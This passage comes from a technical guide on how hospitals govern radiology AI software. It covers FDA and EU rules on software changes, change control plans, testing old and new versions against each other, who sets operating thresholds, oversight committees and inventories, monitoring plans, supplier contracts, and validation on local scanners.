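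The table applies both tests to five common changes. Neither guidance document has a specific rule on retraining or thresholds in imaging AI, so a regulator could disagree with those entries.

| Change | US, 510(k) device | EU, product with a pre-MDR certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix that restores the cleared specification | Usually no submission; document it | Not significant if the bug posed no safety risk |
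| Retraining on new data | Submission likely if accuracy could change significantly in either direction | Unclear if the architecture stays the same; significant if safety or performance suffers |
| Support for a new scanner | Submission likely if accuracy on its images could differ significantly | Not significant if the scanner is within the certified range and performance holds |
| New default threshold | Submission likely if sensitivity or specificity could change significantly | Probably significant if more missed disease or false alarms worsen the balance of benefit and risk |
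| New intended use | Submission required | Significant |

The operating threshold is easy to overlook because it may be a single number in a settings file. The FDA lists the cut-off among the performance specifications of laboratory tests, and the threshold has the same function in imaging. A manufacturer that changes the threshold therefore has to justify the new balance between missed disease and false alarms.

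### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make certain changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Its current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced the December 2024 edition. Both editions divide a plan into the same three parts.

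The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The list should be short and specific. Suitable entries include retraining on more data of the same kind, support for other makes of scanner, and better performance in a subgroup of the patients already covered. The description also states whether updates install automatically and whether every customer gets the same version, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the August text (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). A plan can allow the manufacturer to adapt the software to one hospital, so two hospitals with the same product may run different models.

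The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests with acceptance limits, and release to users. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends testing on data kept separate from development, generally from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails its acceptance limits because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

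The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of every change, first separately and then in combination. For example, adding support for a new detector and retraining the model may each be harmless alone, but the detector may have been tested only with the old model.

Under American law, a device is generally adulterated and misbranded if its manufacturer departs from its change control plan. Al-Faruque's *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (2024) reports that the FDA can authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws a deficient plan, so some products have no plan even though their manufacturers proposed one. A hospital can check the FDA's authorisation letter, which should give the title and version number of any authorised plan.

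### A short plan for a new X-ray detector

The FDA's 2024 edition includes a hypothetical case, close to what many hospitals need, of an AI that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its plan allows retraining and support for additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer may add a machine without a new submission if the AI's performance on it is statistically equivalent to its performance on the machines already supported.

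The invented plan below does the same for the pneumothorax AI and a new detector, called N. A real plan would be much longer.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modification | The manufacturer adds detector N to the supported list. The model, threshold and intended use stay the same. |
| Test data | 500 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without, all from detector N, from at least five hospitals that supplied no development data. |
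| Reference standard | Two chest radiologists read each X-ray without the AI result. A third settles disagreements. |
| Acceptance limits | The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is at least 85 percent for sensitivity and 92 percent for specificity. On 1,000 stored X-rays from older detectors, the new release gives the same scores as the old one. |
| If a limit fails | The manufacturer records the failure and does not add the detector. |
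| User notice | Thirty days before release, customers receive the new version number, the results for detector N and revised instructions. Each hospital decides when to activate support for N. |
| Monitoring and rollback | For 90 days the manufacturer compares flag rates on N with those on older detectors. If, after 500 examinations at a hospital, the rate on N is less than half or more than double, it switches off support for N within one working day, informs all users and gives the hospital a list of affected examinations. |
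| Impact assessment | The benefit is AI support for patients examined on N. The main risk is that N's image processing lowers the scores and the AI misses disease. The acceptance limits, the flag-rate check and the radiologist's own reading reduce that risk. |

Acceptance limits are useful only if the sample is large enough. With the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, the AI must find at least 441 of the 500 pneumothoraces to pass. A version with a true sensitivity of 90 percent on detector N will pass about 92 percent of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 85 percent will pass between 2 and 3 percent of the time. With only 100 pneumothoraces, the AI would need to find at least 92, and a version with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would fail about two times in three. A manufacturer with so few cases might respond to commercial pressure by loosening the limit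 instead of collecting more, so a hospital should check the number of positive cases before the reported percentage.

### What a plan cannot cover

A PCCP must keep the device within its intended use and, with few exceptions, within its authorised indications. In the feeding-tube case, the manufacturer also trains the model to detect pneumothorax, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. Similarly, a manufacturer could not use a plan to extend an adult product to children, who are outside its intended population.

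A change can also fall outside the authorisation even if it is in the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the change needs a new submission. Modifying the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

The plan authorises the manufacturer to change its own device. It does not permit the hospital to retrain the model, nor does it make the AI suitable for new image processing installed by a scanner vendor. It also has no legal effect in Europe. The EU's AI Act will have a partial equivalent, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment. The manufacturer must still satisfy the MDR. A hospital in Boston may therefore receive a retrained model while one in Berlin keeps the old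 version, and results from one hospital may not apply to the other.

### When the update reaches the hospital

The hospital needs to know about an update before it takes effect, but advance notice is not guaranteed, particularly for cloud products that the vendor updates on its own servers. The FDA's 2024 edition suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can review the new instructions first or opt out of an update, but it does not require either. The purchase contract should therefore set a notice period and give the hospital the right to delay an update.

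Useful release notes state whether an update changed the model, the threshold, the image preparation or only the display. They give the performance of the old and new versions on the same test set, with separate results by scanner. They also state whether the manufacturer relied on a new regulatory submission, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) or its own decision that neither was necessary. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to ask suppliers whether they revalidate performance after updates.

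The hospital also needs a version record. In the United Kingdom, regulations in force since October 2024 require providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists lists the required fields as company, brand name, current version, and the years in which the software was originally installed and the current version was installed. The year is not precise enough for an investigation. If a patient had a scan on 14 May and the hospital updated the AI that month, the investigator needs the exact date and time of the update to tell which version analysed the scan. The record should also include the threshold and any local settings, and ideally the AI should store its version number with every result.

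### Running both versions on the same examinations

An example in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance shows why release notes are not enough. A department updated software that measures the volume of lung nodules on chest CT, and soon noticed that the number and size of the reported nodules had changed. It then audited scans that both versions had analysed. The two versions reported different numbers of nodules in 80 percent of cases. In about 20 percent of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up.

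The guidance gives no sample size, so the percentages could be imprecise. It also does not report which version was more accurate, and the new one may have been better. But the department learned of the difference only after the update was live, when some patients could already have received a different follow-up plan. It could have found the same disagreement without affecting anyone's care by running both versions on stored scans before the update.

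To compare a new version of the AI software with the old one, the hospital selects recent consecutive examinations from every scanner that sends images to the AI, and adds confirmed cases of disease if there are too few. It should leave out any images it gave the manufacturer for retraining, because the new model may have been trained on them. Staff first rerun the old version and check that it reproduces the stored results. If it does not, the test installation differs from the live one and the comparison is unreliable. They then run the new version and list every examination on which the two outputs differ.

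Only those examinations need expert review to show which version is better, because cases that both versions get right or wrong cancel out. Suppose the two versions of the pneumothorax AI disagree on 40 of 1,000 chest X-rays. Reviewers, who do not know which version gave which answer, find:

| Reviewers' finding | Only the new version is right | Only the old version is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present (8) | 6 | 2 |
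| Pneumothorax absent (32) | 8 | 24 |

The new version finds four more pneumothoraces overall and raises 16 more false alarms. If the versions were equally good at detecting disease, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time, so the improvement may not be real. The increase in false alarms almost certainly is real, because a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two methods disagree. It doesn't count pneumothoraces that both versions missed, so a hospital that wants the actual sensitivity also needs to review a sample of the examinations on which the versions agreed.

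For software that takes measurements, such as nodule volume, the hospital should apply its own follow-up protocol to the results from the old and new versions and count the patients whose plan would change. The average difference between versions is not enough, because it can be close to zero even when many nodules cross a threshold that affects treatment.

Updates can also distort comparisons between follow-up scans and earlier ones. Suppose the old version measured a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres last year, and the new version draws nodule borders slightly wider and measures the same nodule at 130. If the protocol treats a 25 percent increase as growth, a stable nodule will appear to be growing. A new version that measures smaller volumes is more dangerous because it can hide real growth. After such an update, the radiologist should rerun the earlier scan on the new version so that both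 measurements come from the same software.

The hospital should also keep the results of the version it first validated and compare each update with both that version and the previous one. Otherwise it can, like a manufacturer, accept a series of small losses in performance that add up.

### Approval and rollback

The hospital should write down its acceptance limits before it sees the results. In the example, an emergency department might accept 16 more false alarms for the chance of finding four more pneumothoraces. A breast screening programme might not accept the same trade-off, because each false alarm can mean another appointment and perhaps a biopsy. The person who approves the update records the decision, the evidence for it and the date of activation.

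Approval should also depend on a rollback plan that staff have tested. The old version may no longer run after an operating-system upgrade, or the vendor may have stopped supporting it. If the update fixed a security weakness, rolling back will reintroduce it. In that case, it may be safer to switch the AI off and read images without it.

Reinstalling the old software does not correct results the new version has already produced. Staff need to use the version record to find the examinations the new version processed, decide which results could have affected care and ask radiologists to review them. For the lung-nodule software, this would mean checking follow-up plans as well as measurements.

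### Who may change an operating threshold

The manufacturer sets the default threshold and must assess any change to it under the tests above. A hospital may choose another value only if the instructions for use allow it and the value is within the permitted range. The hospital should then treat the change as an update by comparing the old and new settings on the same examinations, approving the result and entering it in the version record. A radiologist can disagree with a flag but should not change the setting for everyone else.

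If the instructions provide no adjustable setting, the hospital should ask the manufacturer. In the mammography case from the Royal College of Radiologists, the AI flagged nearly half of all examinations after the upgrade. A threshold calibrated for the new image processing returned the rate to the expected level while sensitivity stayed high. Even an urgent clinical need for a new threshold does not authorize the hospital to set one. Until the manufacturer provides a permitted value, the hospital can suspend the AI or limit its use to unchanged scanners.

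A hospital goes beyond the authorised use when it sets a value the instructions do not permit, even if it leaves the AI's own settings unchanged. Suppose the AI sends its raw scores to the archive, and the hospital's IT staff write a rule that moves only X-rays scoring above 0.8 to the top of the reading list, although the manufacturer's threshold is 0.5. The AI still works as designed, but patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.8 lose the priority on which the manufacturer's evidence is based.

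The legal consequences of changing a threshold depend on the country and the size of the change. In the United States, doctors have wide freedom to use an authorised device in unapproved ways for their own patients, but a large enough threshold change could make the hospital a remanufacturer, though it is unclear exactly how large. In the EU, Article 16 of the MDR transfers the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance. Even where no regulator would object, the hospital can no longer rely on the manufacturer's performance figures and would itself have to justify the new threshold after an incident.

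### Quick updates or fixed versions

A manufacturer that can update quickly can correct a known pattern of missed disease at every hospital within weeks. It can also adapt the software to new scanners. A hospital that refuses every update keeps faults that the manufacturer has already corrected elsewhere. Skipping several releases also makes the eventual update harder to check, because many changes arrive together and a difference in the results could come from any of them.

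The main argument for fixed versions is that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A clinical trial tests a particular version, and its results become less relevant with each retraining. Radiologists learn when a version tends to be wrong, and an update can make that experience misleading. Retraining can also help some hospitals at the expense of others, as *Regulating AI Adaptation* found for pneumothorax models. Another argument is the work of checking updates. A department with 15 AI products, each updated four times a year, would have to compare old and new versions 60 times a year. Few departments have the staff for that, so frequent updates could go unchecked.

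How soon an update should be installed depends on what it changes. Security patches and fixes for lost results should be installed quickly, after a short check that the outputs on a stored set of examinations are unchanged, apart from any results the fix was meant to restore. A new model, threshold or measurement method should wait for a full paired comparison, and most departments could manage one or two such releases a year. If a fault is already harming patients, the hospital should suspend the affected function while it tests the correction, because using either the faulty version or an untested replacement could cause harm.

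## Assigning responsibility inside the hospital

Someone in the hospital has to approve each update, notice when the flag rate changes and switch the AI off if it becomes unsafe. These jobs involve several departments. Radiologists use the results, IT staff run the servers, medical physicists test the scanners and the procurement office holds the contract. Unless the hospital assigns each job to a named person, every department can assume that another one is doing it.

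### Committees and named owners

A large hospital can divide responsibility for AI software among an institution-wide AI committee, a radiology subcommittee and an owner for each tool. The committee sets the rules for all clinical AI, pays for shared systems and decides how much risk the hospital will accept. The subcommittee compares imaging products, approves updates and reviews monitoring results. The owner, usually a radiologist who uses the tool, checks its figures every week and is the first to deal with problems.

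A small hospital may need only one oversight group, but it still needs a named owner for each tool, because a committee that meets monthly cannot respond on the day an AI starts flagging half of all mammograms. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, written for heart imaging and related tests, calls for both a named clinical owner and a multidisciplinary oversight body. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to designate one person to monitor AI after deployment and report regularly to the clinical director. That person can own several tools, but each tool needs a deputy for when the owner is away.

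*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes what each profession brings to the group. Radiologists know the workflow, data scientists can validate and monitor a model, IT staff handle integration and security, and administrators control the money. Medical physicists are useful too, because they already check that imaging equipment works safely. Several radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) wanted medical physicists in the group, and two also wanted patients and trainee radiologists.

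The AI's owner depends on other departments for warning of changes that could affect the software. Medical physics usually hears first about scanner upgrades, and IT staff know about changes to the archive or the routing rules. A simple safeguard is to require that the owner see the request before anyone completes such a change. This would have given Mayo's engineers a chance to correct the routing rule before their nerve-fibre algorithm stopped running.

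In England the owner also works with the clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the risks of health software. The relevant NHS standard is DCB0160, the counterpart of DCB0129 for organisations that use the software. The owner provides details of the AI's known failures and the safeguards against them for the hospital's hazard log.

### Central or departmental control

Hospitals faced a similar choice when cardiology, obstetrics and other specialties began to share imaging systems with radiology. *HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community White Papers* describes two models from that period. In the centralised model, a single body decides for all specialties. In the distributed model, the hospital sets common policies and each specialty decides within them.

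Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large English trust, put its AI board in radiology but drew the members from across the organisation. Cairns, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, list radiologists, radiographers, clinical scientists, emergency and acute-medicine doctors, AI researchers, managers, and IT and governance staff. The board meets monthly and works with a ten-member patient group. It scores products to decide which to examine further, and keeps the scores so that later staff can see why the trust took or rejected a product. The trust also built a test server where staff can try products on de-identified images without touching the clinical archive.

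The Leeds board already existed in May 2026, when the trust was still installing its monitoring system, starting with chest X-rays. Cairns and colleagues report that limited IT resources can delay projects even when clinicians support them. They also report that approved tools now reach the clinic sooner, but they give no figures.

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an American health system with several hospitals, where a steering committee of radiologists and IT staff answers to both the radiology chair and the chief information officer. The health system needed the committee because one AI platform would serve all its sites. Its first project measured liver fat on CT. Penn Medicine presented a very similar project in a 2024 webinar summarised by SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, so the two accounts probably describe the same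 organisation. Penn's committee follows each product from the first vendor demonstration to monitoring.

At Greensboro Radiology, whose neuroradiologist Walter Wiggins spoke at the same webinar, the radiologists themselves are in control. Its team tests products under local conditions and has declined some FDA-cleared ones because they performed unexpectedly badly.

Central control saves work because one security review can cover several departments, and a central group can notice when two of them are about to buy the same thing. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* attributes duplicated effort and poor use of resources to separate decision-making. But a distant committee can choose the wrong tools. One British radiologist told Chow and colleagues that instructions from regional bodies may not match what an individual trust needs. Another wanted governance at the level of the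 regional imaging network, so that trusts could share the few experts they have.

None of these accounts measures whether one structure protects patients better than another. The most defensible approach is to assign each decision according to how quickly it must be made and what knowledge it requires. The hospital can manage contracts, security and shared monitoring systems centrally. The clinicians who deal with a tool's errors should decide what error rates are acceptable. They should also have the power to stop the tool, because they will usually be the first to see that something is wrong.

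### The inventory

A hospital cannot assign owners for its AI products until it knows which ones it has. Some are bought formally, but others come with a new scanner, an archive upgrade or a research project. The British radiation rules require only five of the fields below. The entries are invented and describe the pneumothorax AI from the earlier examples.

| Field | Example entry | Required by British radiation rules |
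|---|---|---|
| Software company | Company C | Yes |
| Brand name | Product P | Yes |
| Current version | 3.2.1 | Yes |
| Year of original installation | 2025 | Yes |
| Year the current version was installed | 2026 (14 May, 07:30) | Yes, but only the year |
| Threshold and local settings | 0.5, the manufacturer's default | No |
| Permitted patients and images | Adults, frontal chest X-rays | No |
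| Machines that send images | Emergency department rooms 1 and 2 | No |
| Dependencies | Study description "CHEST", routing rule 12, archive version | No |
| Owner and deputy | Dr A, Dr B | No |
| Contract end and next review | March 2028, January 2027 | No |

The dependencies field needs the most care because, when someone proposes renaming a study description, staff can search it to see which AI products will stop receiving images.

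The Royal College of Radiologists suggests going beyond the legal duty by also listing AI for images made without ionising radiation, such as MRI and ultrasound. AI that reconstructs or cleans up images on the scanner is also worth listing, because a new version can affect every other AI in the department.

### A monitoring plan on one page

Each entry in the inventory needs a plan that states what staff will check, how often, and what result will make them act. The Royal College of Radiologists groups the checks under people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether every relevant image gets a prompt result) and product (whether the results are right).

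The plan below is for the same pneumothorax AI in a hospital that takes 250 eligible chest X-rays a week. The numbers are invented and follow the earlier table, with 100 pneumothoraces per 1,000 X-rays.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Product P, version 3.2.1, threshold 0.5 |
| Purpose | Moves X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the reading list. A radiologist still reads every X-ray. |
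| Use for | Adults, frontal chest X-rays, emergency department rooms 1 and 2 |
| Do not use for | Children, other machines, or ruling out a pneumothorax before the radiologist's report |
| Owner and time allowed | Dr A (deputy Dr B). Fifteen minutes a week and three hours a month, written into both job plans. |
| Expected performance | Flag rate 13.5 percent, sensitivity 90 percent, specificity 95 percent |
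| Process check, weekly | Archive staff compare eligible X-rays with AI results. Investigate if fewer than 98 percent have a result. An automatic alert goes out if no result arrives for four hours in the daytime. |
| Product check, weekly | Count the flags, in total and by room. Investigate if the total is below 18 or above 49. |
| Product check, every four weeks | Compare the AI with the radiologists' reports and review each disagreement (about 55 expected). Investigate if there are more than 80, or if the AI missed 16 or more of 100 pneumothoraces. |
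| People check, quarterly | Ask emergency doctors, radiographers and radiologists how they use the flags. Retrain staff if anyone treats an unflagged X-ray as normal. |
| Recheck before further use | New AI version or threshold, new X-ray machine, new image processing, new patient group |
| Stop immediately if | A result appears under the wrong patient, an unapproved version is running, or the AI missed 20 or more of 100 pneumothoraces |
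| Who may stop it | The duty radiologist or the archive manager, at any hour |
| Who may restart it | The radiology AI subcommittee, after a written review |
| While it is off | The emergency department phones radiology about urgent X-rays. Radiologists read the rest in order of clinical urgency. |
| Reporting | Results to the subcommittee every month. Any case of possible harm to the clinical safety officer and the incident system on the same day. |

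The limits come from the expected figures. In a week with 250 X-rays and a true flag rate of 13.5 percent, the AI will flag about 34, and the count will fall outside 18 to 49 by chance roughly once in six years. Missed cases have two limits, 16 and 20 per 100 pneumothoraces. If sensitivity is still 90 percent, the AI will miss 20 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time, so reaching that limit justifies stopping. But if sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent, the AI will still miss fewer than 20 in 46 percent of months. The lower limit detects such a fall 87 percent of the time, but produces one false alarm about every two years.

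Most emergency departments see far fewer than 100 pneumothoraces a month, so they would have to combine several months of cases. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example of such a slower rule. If the disagreement rate between the AI and radiologists in pneumothorax cases rises from 3 to 8 percent over two consecutive audits, the department reviews the affected cases and monitors all pneumothorax results more closely until it knows the cause.

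It should be easy to stop the AI and harder to restart it. If it is stopped wrongly, some patients lose their priority for a few hours, which the phone calls partly offset, but wrongly keeping it running can affect every patient until someone else notices.

The reporting row has to include a definition of an AI incident. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so there was no clear way to report one to the vendor. For this tool, the hospital could count any pneumothorax that the AI failed to flag and staff treated late. This would include cases where the radiologist's report was correct, because the radiologist may have read the unflagged X-ray hours later than a flagged one.

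### What to ask the supplier and put in the contract

Some of the figures in the plan have to come from the supplier. The Royal College of Radiologists publishes a list of questions to put to suppliers. Several are requests for documents the manufacturer should already have, such as a summary of its surveillance plan and, in England, its clinical safety case or hazard log. Others cover where in the UK the manufacturer has tested the AI since release, how accuracy varies by sex, age and ethnicity, and whether the manufacturer collects incident reports from all its customers and tells the others about them. The last question is particularly useful because a hospital has no other easy way to learn that the same fault has appeared elsewhere.

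Many hospitals buy AI through a platform that runs products from several companies. The platform supplier may hold the usage logs while the model's manufacturer holds the accuracy data. The Royal College therefore advises hospitals to ask which of them produces the surveillance data and how they share it. If the hospital's only contract is with the platform supplier, that contract should require the supplier to get the same commitments from each manufacturer.

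The European Society of Radiology's consensus statement, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), recommends that suppliers give hospitals continuous access to performance data, baseline accuracy with confidence intervals, and combined results from all users. Suppliers should also present a review every 6 to 12 months. Fourteen experts voted on draft statements in two rounds, and the final version includes the 12 that at least 75 percent supported. Suppliers can ignore a consensus statement, so a hospital that wants these commitments has to write them into the contract.

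*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds cybersecurity, version control, the ability to audit the system and the allocation of responsibility after an adverse event to the points a buyer should settle. For the chest X-ray tool, useful terms would be:

| Subject | Example term |
|---|---|
| Hospital's access to data | The hospital can export every score, flag, time stamp and version number in a standard format, at no extra charge, during the contract and for a year afterwards. |
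| Supplier's access to images | For an investigation, the supplier receives only de-identified images, through an agreed route, and deletes them when the case closes. |
| Updates | Thirty days' written notice, test results for the old and new versions, and the right to delay. For urgent security fixes, notice as early as possible. |
| Faults | An engineer replies within one working day if the hospital has stopped the AI for safety reasons. |
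| Stopping | The hospital may suspend the AI at any time without penalty and pays no fee while a confirmed fault keeps it off. |

The hospital and supplier need to agree on the supplier's access to images before the first incident. Two radiologists in the interview study described data-protection approval as an obstacle, and one called it the biggest challenge in implementing monitoring. Two also thought that hospitals should receive something, such as a discount or paid research time, in return for the performance data they give to private companies. Hospitals can negotiate this most easily before they sign the contract.

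### Which guidance is binding

*From scanner to scalpel* notes that many health systems leave decisions about validation and oversight to individual organisations. Professional bodies have published a good deal of guidance, but little of it is legally binding.

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a recognition programme called ARCH-AI. According to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, it covers how a facility acquires, deploys, maintains, uses and monitors imaging AI. In *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, Jeffries (2026) reported on 2 December that the college's new accreditation programme will assess facilities' AI governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

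In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on all healthcare AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes many academic health systems. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as non-binding and say it covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. CHAI turned it into practical playbooks in June 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, reported the first award in August. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the certification assesses the organisation, not individual AI products. A certified hospital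 can therefore still have a chest X-ray tool that performs badly on its own machines.

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for hospitals, which it calls deployers. As Cuocolo and colleagues summarise, a hospital must use high-risk AI as instructed, assign people to oversee it, look after the quality of the input data the hospital controls, monitor the outputs and report relevant incidents. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. For medical devices, these duties start in August 2028 with the other high-risk requirements. The exemption for models already on the market also covers the hospitals that use them, with the same 2030 limit for public authorities.

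Six months of logs is not enough for some investigations. A cancer that the AI missed on a mammogram may be found only at the next screening round, two or three years later.

| Source | What it asks of the hospital | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| British radiation rules | Keep the software inventory | Binding since October 2024 |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Name a responsible person, keep an inventory of all imaging AI, monitor people, process and product | Professional guidance |
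| ACR programmes | Show sound governance, deployment and monitoring of imaging AI | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Govern all healthcare AI, report safety events, assess risk and bias | Voluntary |
| European Society of Radiology | Collect performance data through the institution, not through individual doctors | Recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the instructions, oversee, monitor, report, keep logs | Binding for medical devices from August 2028, with exemptions |

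The distinction is less sharp in practice than the last column suggests. NHS organisations in England must also manage clinical risk under DCB0160, and the Royal College of Radiologists interprets this as a responsibility to check that the supplier has a proper surveillance system. American hospitals that receive federal money must not discriminate against patients, whether or not they use AI. After an injury, a court may treat professional guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

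The Royal College and the European Society also differ over who should do the work. The British guidance describes audits by hospital staff, while most of the European statements are requests to suppliers. A hospital needs both, because the supplier can compare hundreds of sites but only the hospital can look up what happened to its patients.

### What hospitals do in practice

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage of evaluation. Their most common method was to compare AI results with radiology reports by hand, often only once, before the AI went live. Only one described using software to extract the diagnoses from the reports. The radiologists complained most often about a lack of time and money. One had done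 the work unpaid, and the vendor had given another no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback.

Some departments had given radiologists a button to agree or disagree with each AI result. One interviewee said that this was not monitoring, because some people click and others do not, and those who do are more likely to click on errors than on normal results. A count of clicks would overstate the error rate in a department of keen users and understate it where people are too busy. The European Society's panel similarly recommended that institutions collect the data systematically instead of relying on volunteers.

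The sample is small, and the researchers chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it. They approached 36, of whom 17 never replied. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants. Ordinary departments were probably doing less monitoring than this group. This is consistent with a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, in which 58 percent of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Many ordinary departments may have started monitoring since 2024.

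Larger surveys represent American hospitals better but cover imaging in less detail. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 responses to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey and estimated that 55 percent of hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images. Of those hospitals, 73 percent get their imaging AI only from sources other than their electronic health record vendor. A committee that begins with the AI in its hospital's record system could therefore overlook most of the hospital's imaging AI.

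*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1 percent of hospitals in the 2024 round of the survey evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after installation. About another 20 percent did so for a few models, and 18 percent did not know. The question covered predictive models in general, such as those that estimate the risk of readmission. Hospitals reported on themselves and did not describe what their monitoring involved, so a yearly look at a vendor's dashboard would have counted. In the same round, three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating AI, which could mean thorough oversight or that nobody is clearly in charge.

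Many European radiologists do not know the rules that apply to them. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 29 percent of those who used AI considered themselves familiar with medical device regulation and post-market surveillance, compared with 10 percent of non-users.

### The cost of monitoring, and smaller hospitals

Hospitals often buy imaging AI to save time, but monitoring it can use up the time saved. Suppose the chest X-ray tool saves a radiologist 20 seconds per examination, or 5.6 hours over 1,000 X-rays. For those X-rays, the plan above requires an hour of weekly checks by the owner and 2.75 hours to review 55 disagreements at three minutes each. Monitoring therefore takes about two-thirds of the time saved, not counting meetings. If a second radiologist reread every X-ray for one minute, the rereading would take almost 17 hours, far more than the AI saves.

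A hospital with a quarter of the X-rays loses time even with the modest plan. The AI saves it 1.4 hours, but the weekly checks still take an hour because they depend little on volume, and the disagreements take another 0.7 hours.

The usual reply is that hospitals should monitor riskier tools more closely. The Royal College of Radiologists advises regular review for tools that look for acute findings such as pneumothorax, and lighter checks for less risky ones, partly so that monitoring does not cancel the productivity gains. Radiologists in the interview study made the same argument about stroke AI. Time saved is also an incomplete measure of value, because a hospital may reasonably accept a tool that saves no staff time if it gets a collapsed lung treated an hour earlier.

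The reply is sound, but it depends on the hospital judging risk before it has much experience with the tool. Staff can come to rely on a "low-risk" measurement for decisions nobody anticipated. Every tool should therefore have an inventory entry, an owner, an automatic count of missing results and a recheck after changes, all of which take little effort. Radiologist reviews, which take the most effort, can then be reserved for tools that could do serious harm.

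Smaller hospitals have less money and fewer specialists to do even this. Richwine and colleagues found that independent hospitals were 24 percentage points less likely than members of a hospital system to use predictive AI, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. Certification does not give a hospital more staff, although the Joint Commission's leaders told Olsen (2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*) that they designed theirs to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

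The Royal College says that a department without the technology for large-scale audits can get equivalent assurance on a smaller scale from a targeted manual review. This is true for finding a tool that has stopped running or that staff misuse, but less so for accuracy, because a hospital with five pneumothoraces a month has too few cases to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity, however carefully it reviews them.

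Hospitals can reduce monitoring time by sharing an owner. If one person does the weekly checks for four small hospitals on the same platform in the same hour, each hospital's monitoring time falls from 1.7 to 0.9 hours, and the AI again saves more time than monitoring takes. Each hospital still needs someone on site who can switch the AI off. A hospital that can find neither a partner nor the staff for the basic checks should not install the tool.

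## Validating the AI on local scanners, before use and after scanner changes

After giving an imaging AI an owner and a monitoring plan, the hospital still has to check whether it works on images from its own scanners. The manufacturer tested it at other hospitals, often on older equipment, and usually chose the default threshold there too. ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* recommends that radiology practices do local acceptance testing before deployment.

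The hospital first lists its scanners and their settings and assembles a test set. It then runs the AI in shadow mode (on live examinations, without showing its output to clinicians), sets the threshold and records a baseline for each scanner. After a change to a scanner, its reconstruction or its image processing, it repeats the steps that the change could affect. Most of the evidence comes from mammography, because screening programmes examine thousands of women in the same way and later learn which of them had cancer.

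### List the scanners and their settings

The inventory lists the machines that send images to each AI. For validation, staff also need each machine's software version, processing settings and protocols. The most reliable source for these is the DICOM headers of recent images, because purchase records may be out of date.

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, show that machines of the same model can differ in software, image processing and dose. They asked British medical physics departments for header data from routine test images, and 28 departments sent data for 498 mammography systems. Each of the seven models had two to seven software versions in use within about a year, and three to ten image processing versions or settings. One screening centre used a processing setting that carried its own name and was found on no other Siemens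 system in the audit. About a third of the Siemens machines used the standard dose. The others used between 80 and 150 percent of it, which changes image noise.

The settings also change over time. One department had kept test images from 26 Hologic machines since 2011, and in any year those machines ran between two and six software versions. One version was in use for ten years, others for only one or two. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it shows how much the inputs vary but not how much that variation affects the AI's results.

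The table lists the header fields that Mackenzie and colleagues used for mammography. Manufacturers store the processing settings in different places.

| What to record | DICOM field |
|---|---|
| Machine model and station name | 0008,1090 and 0008,1010 |
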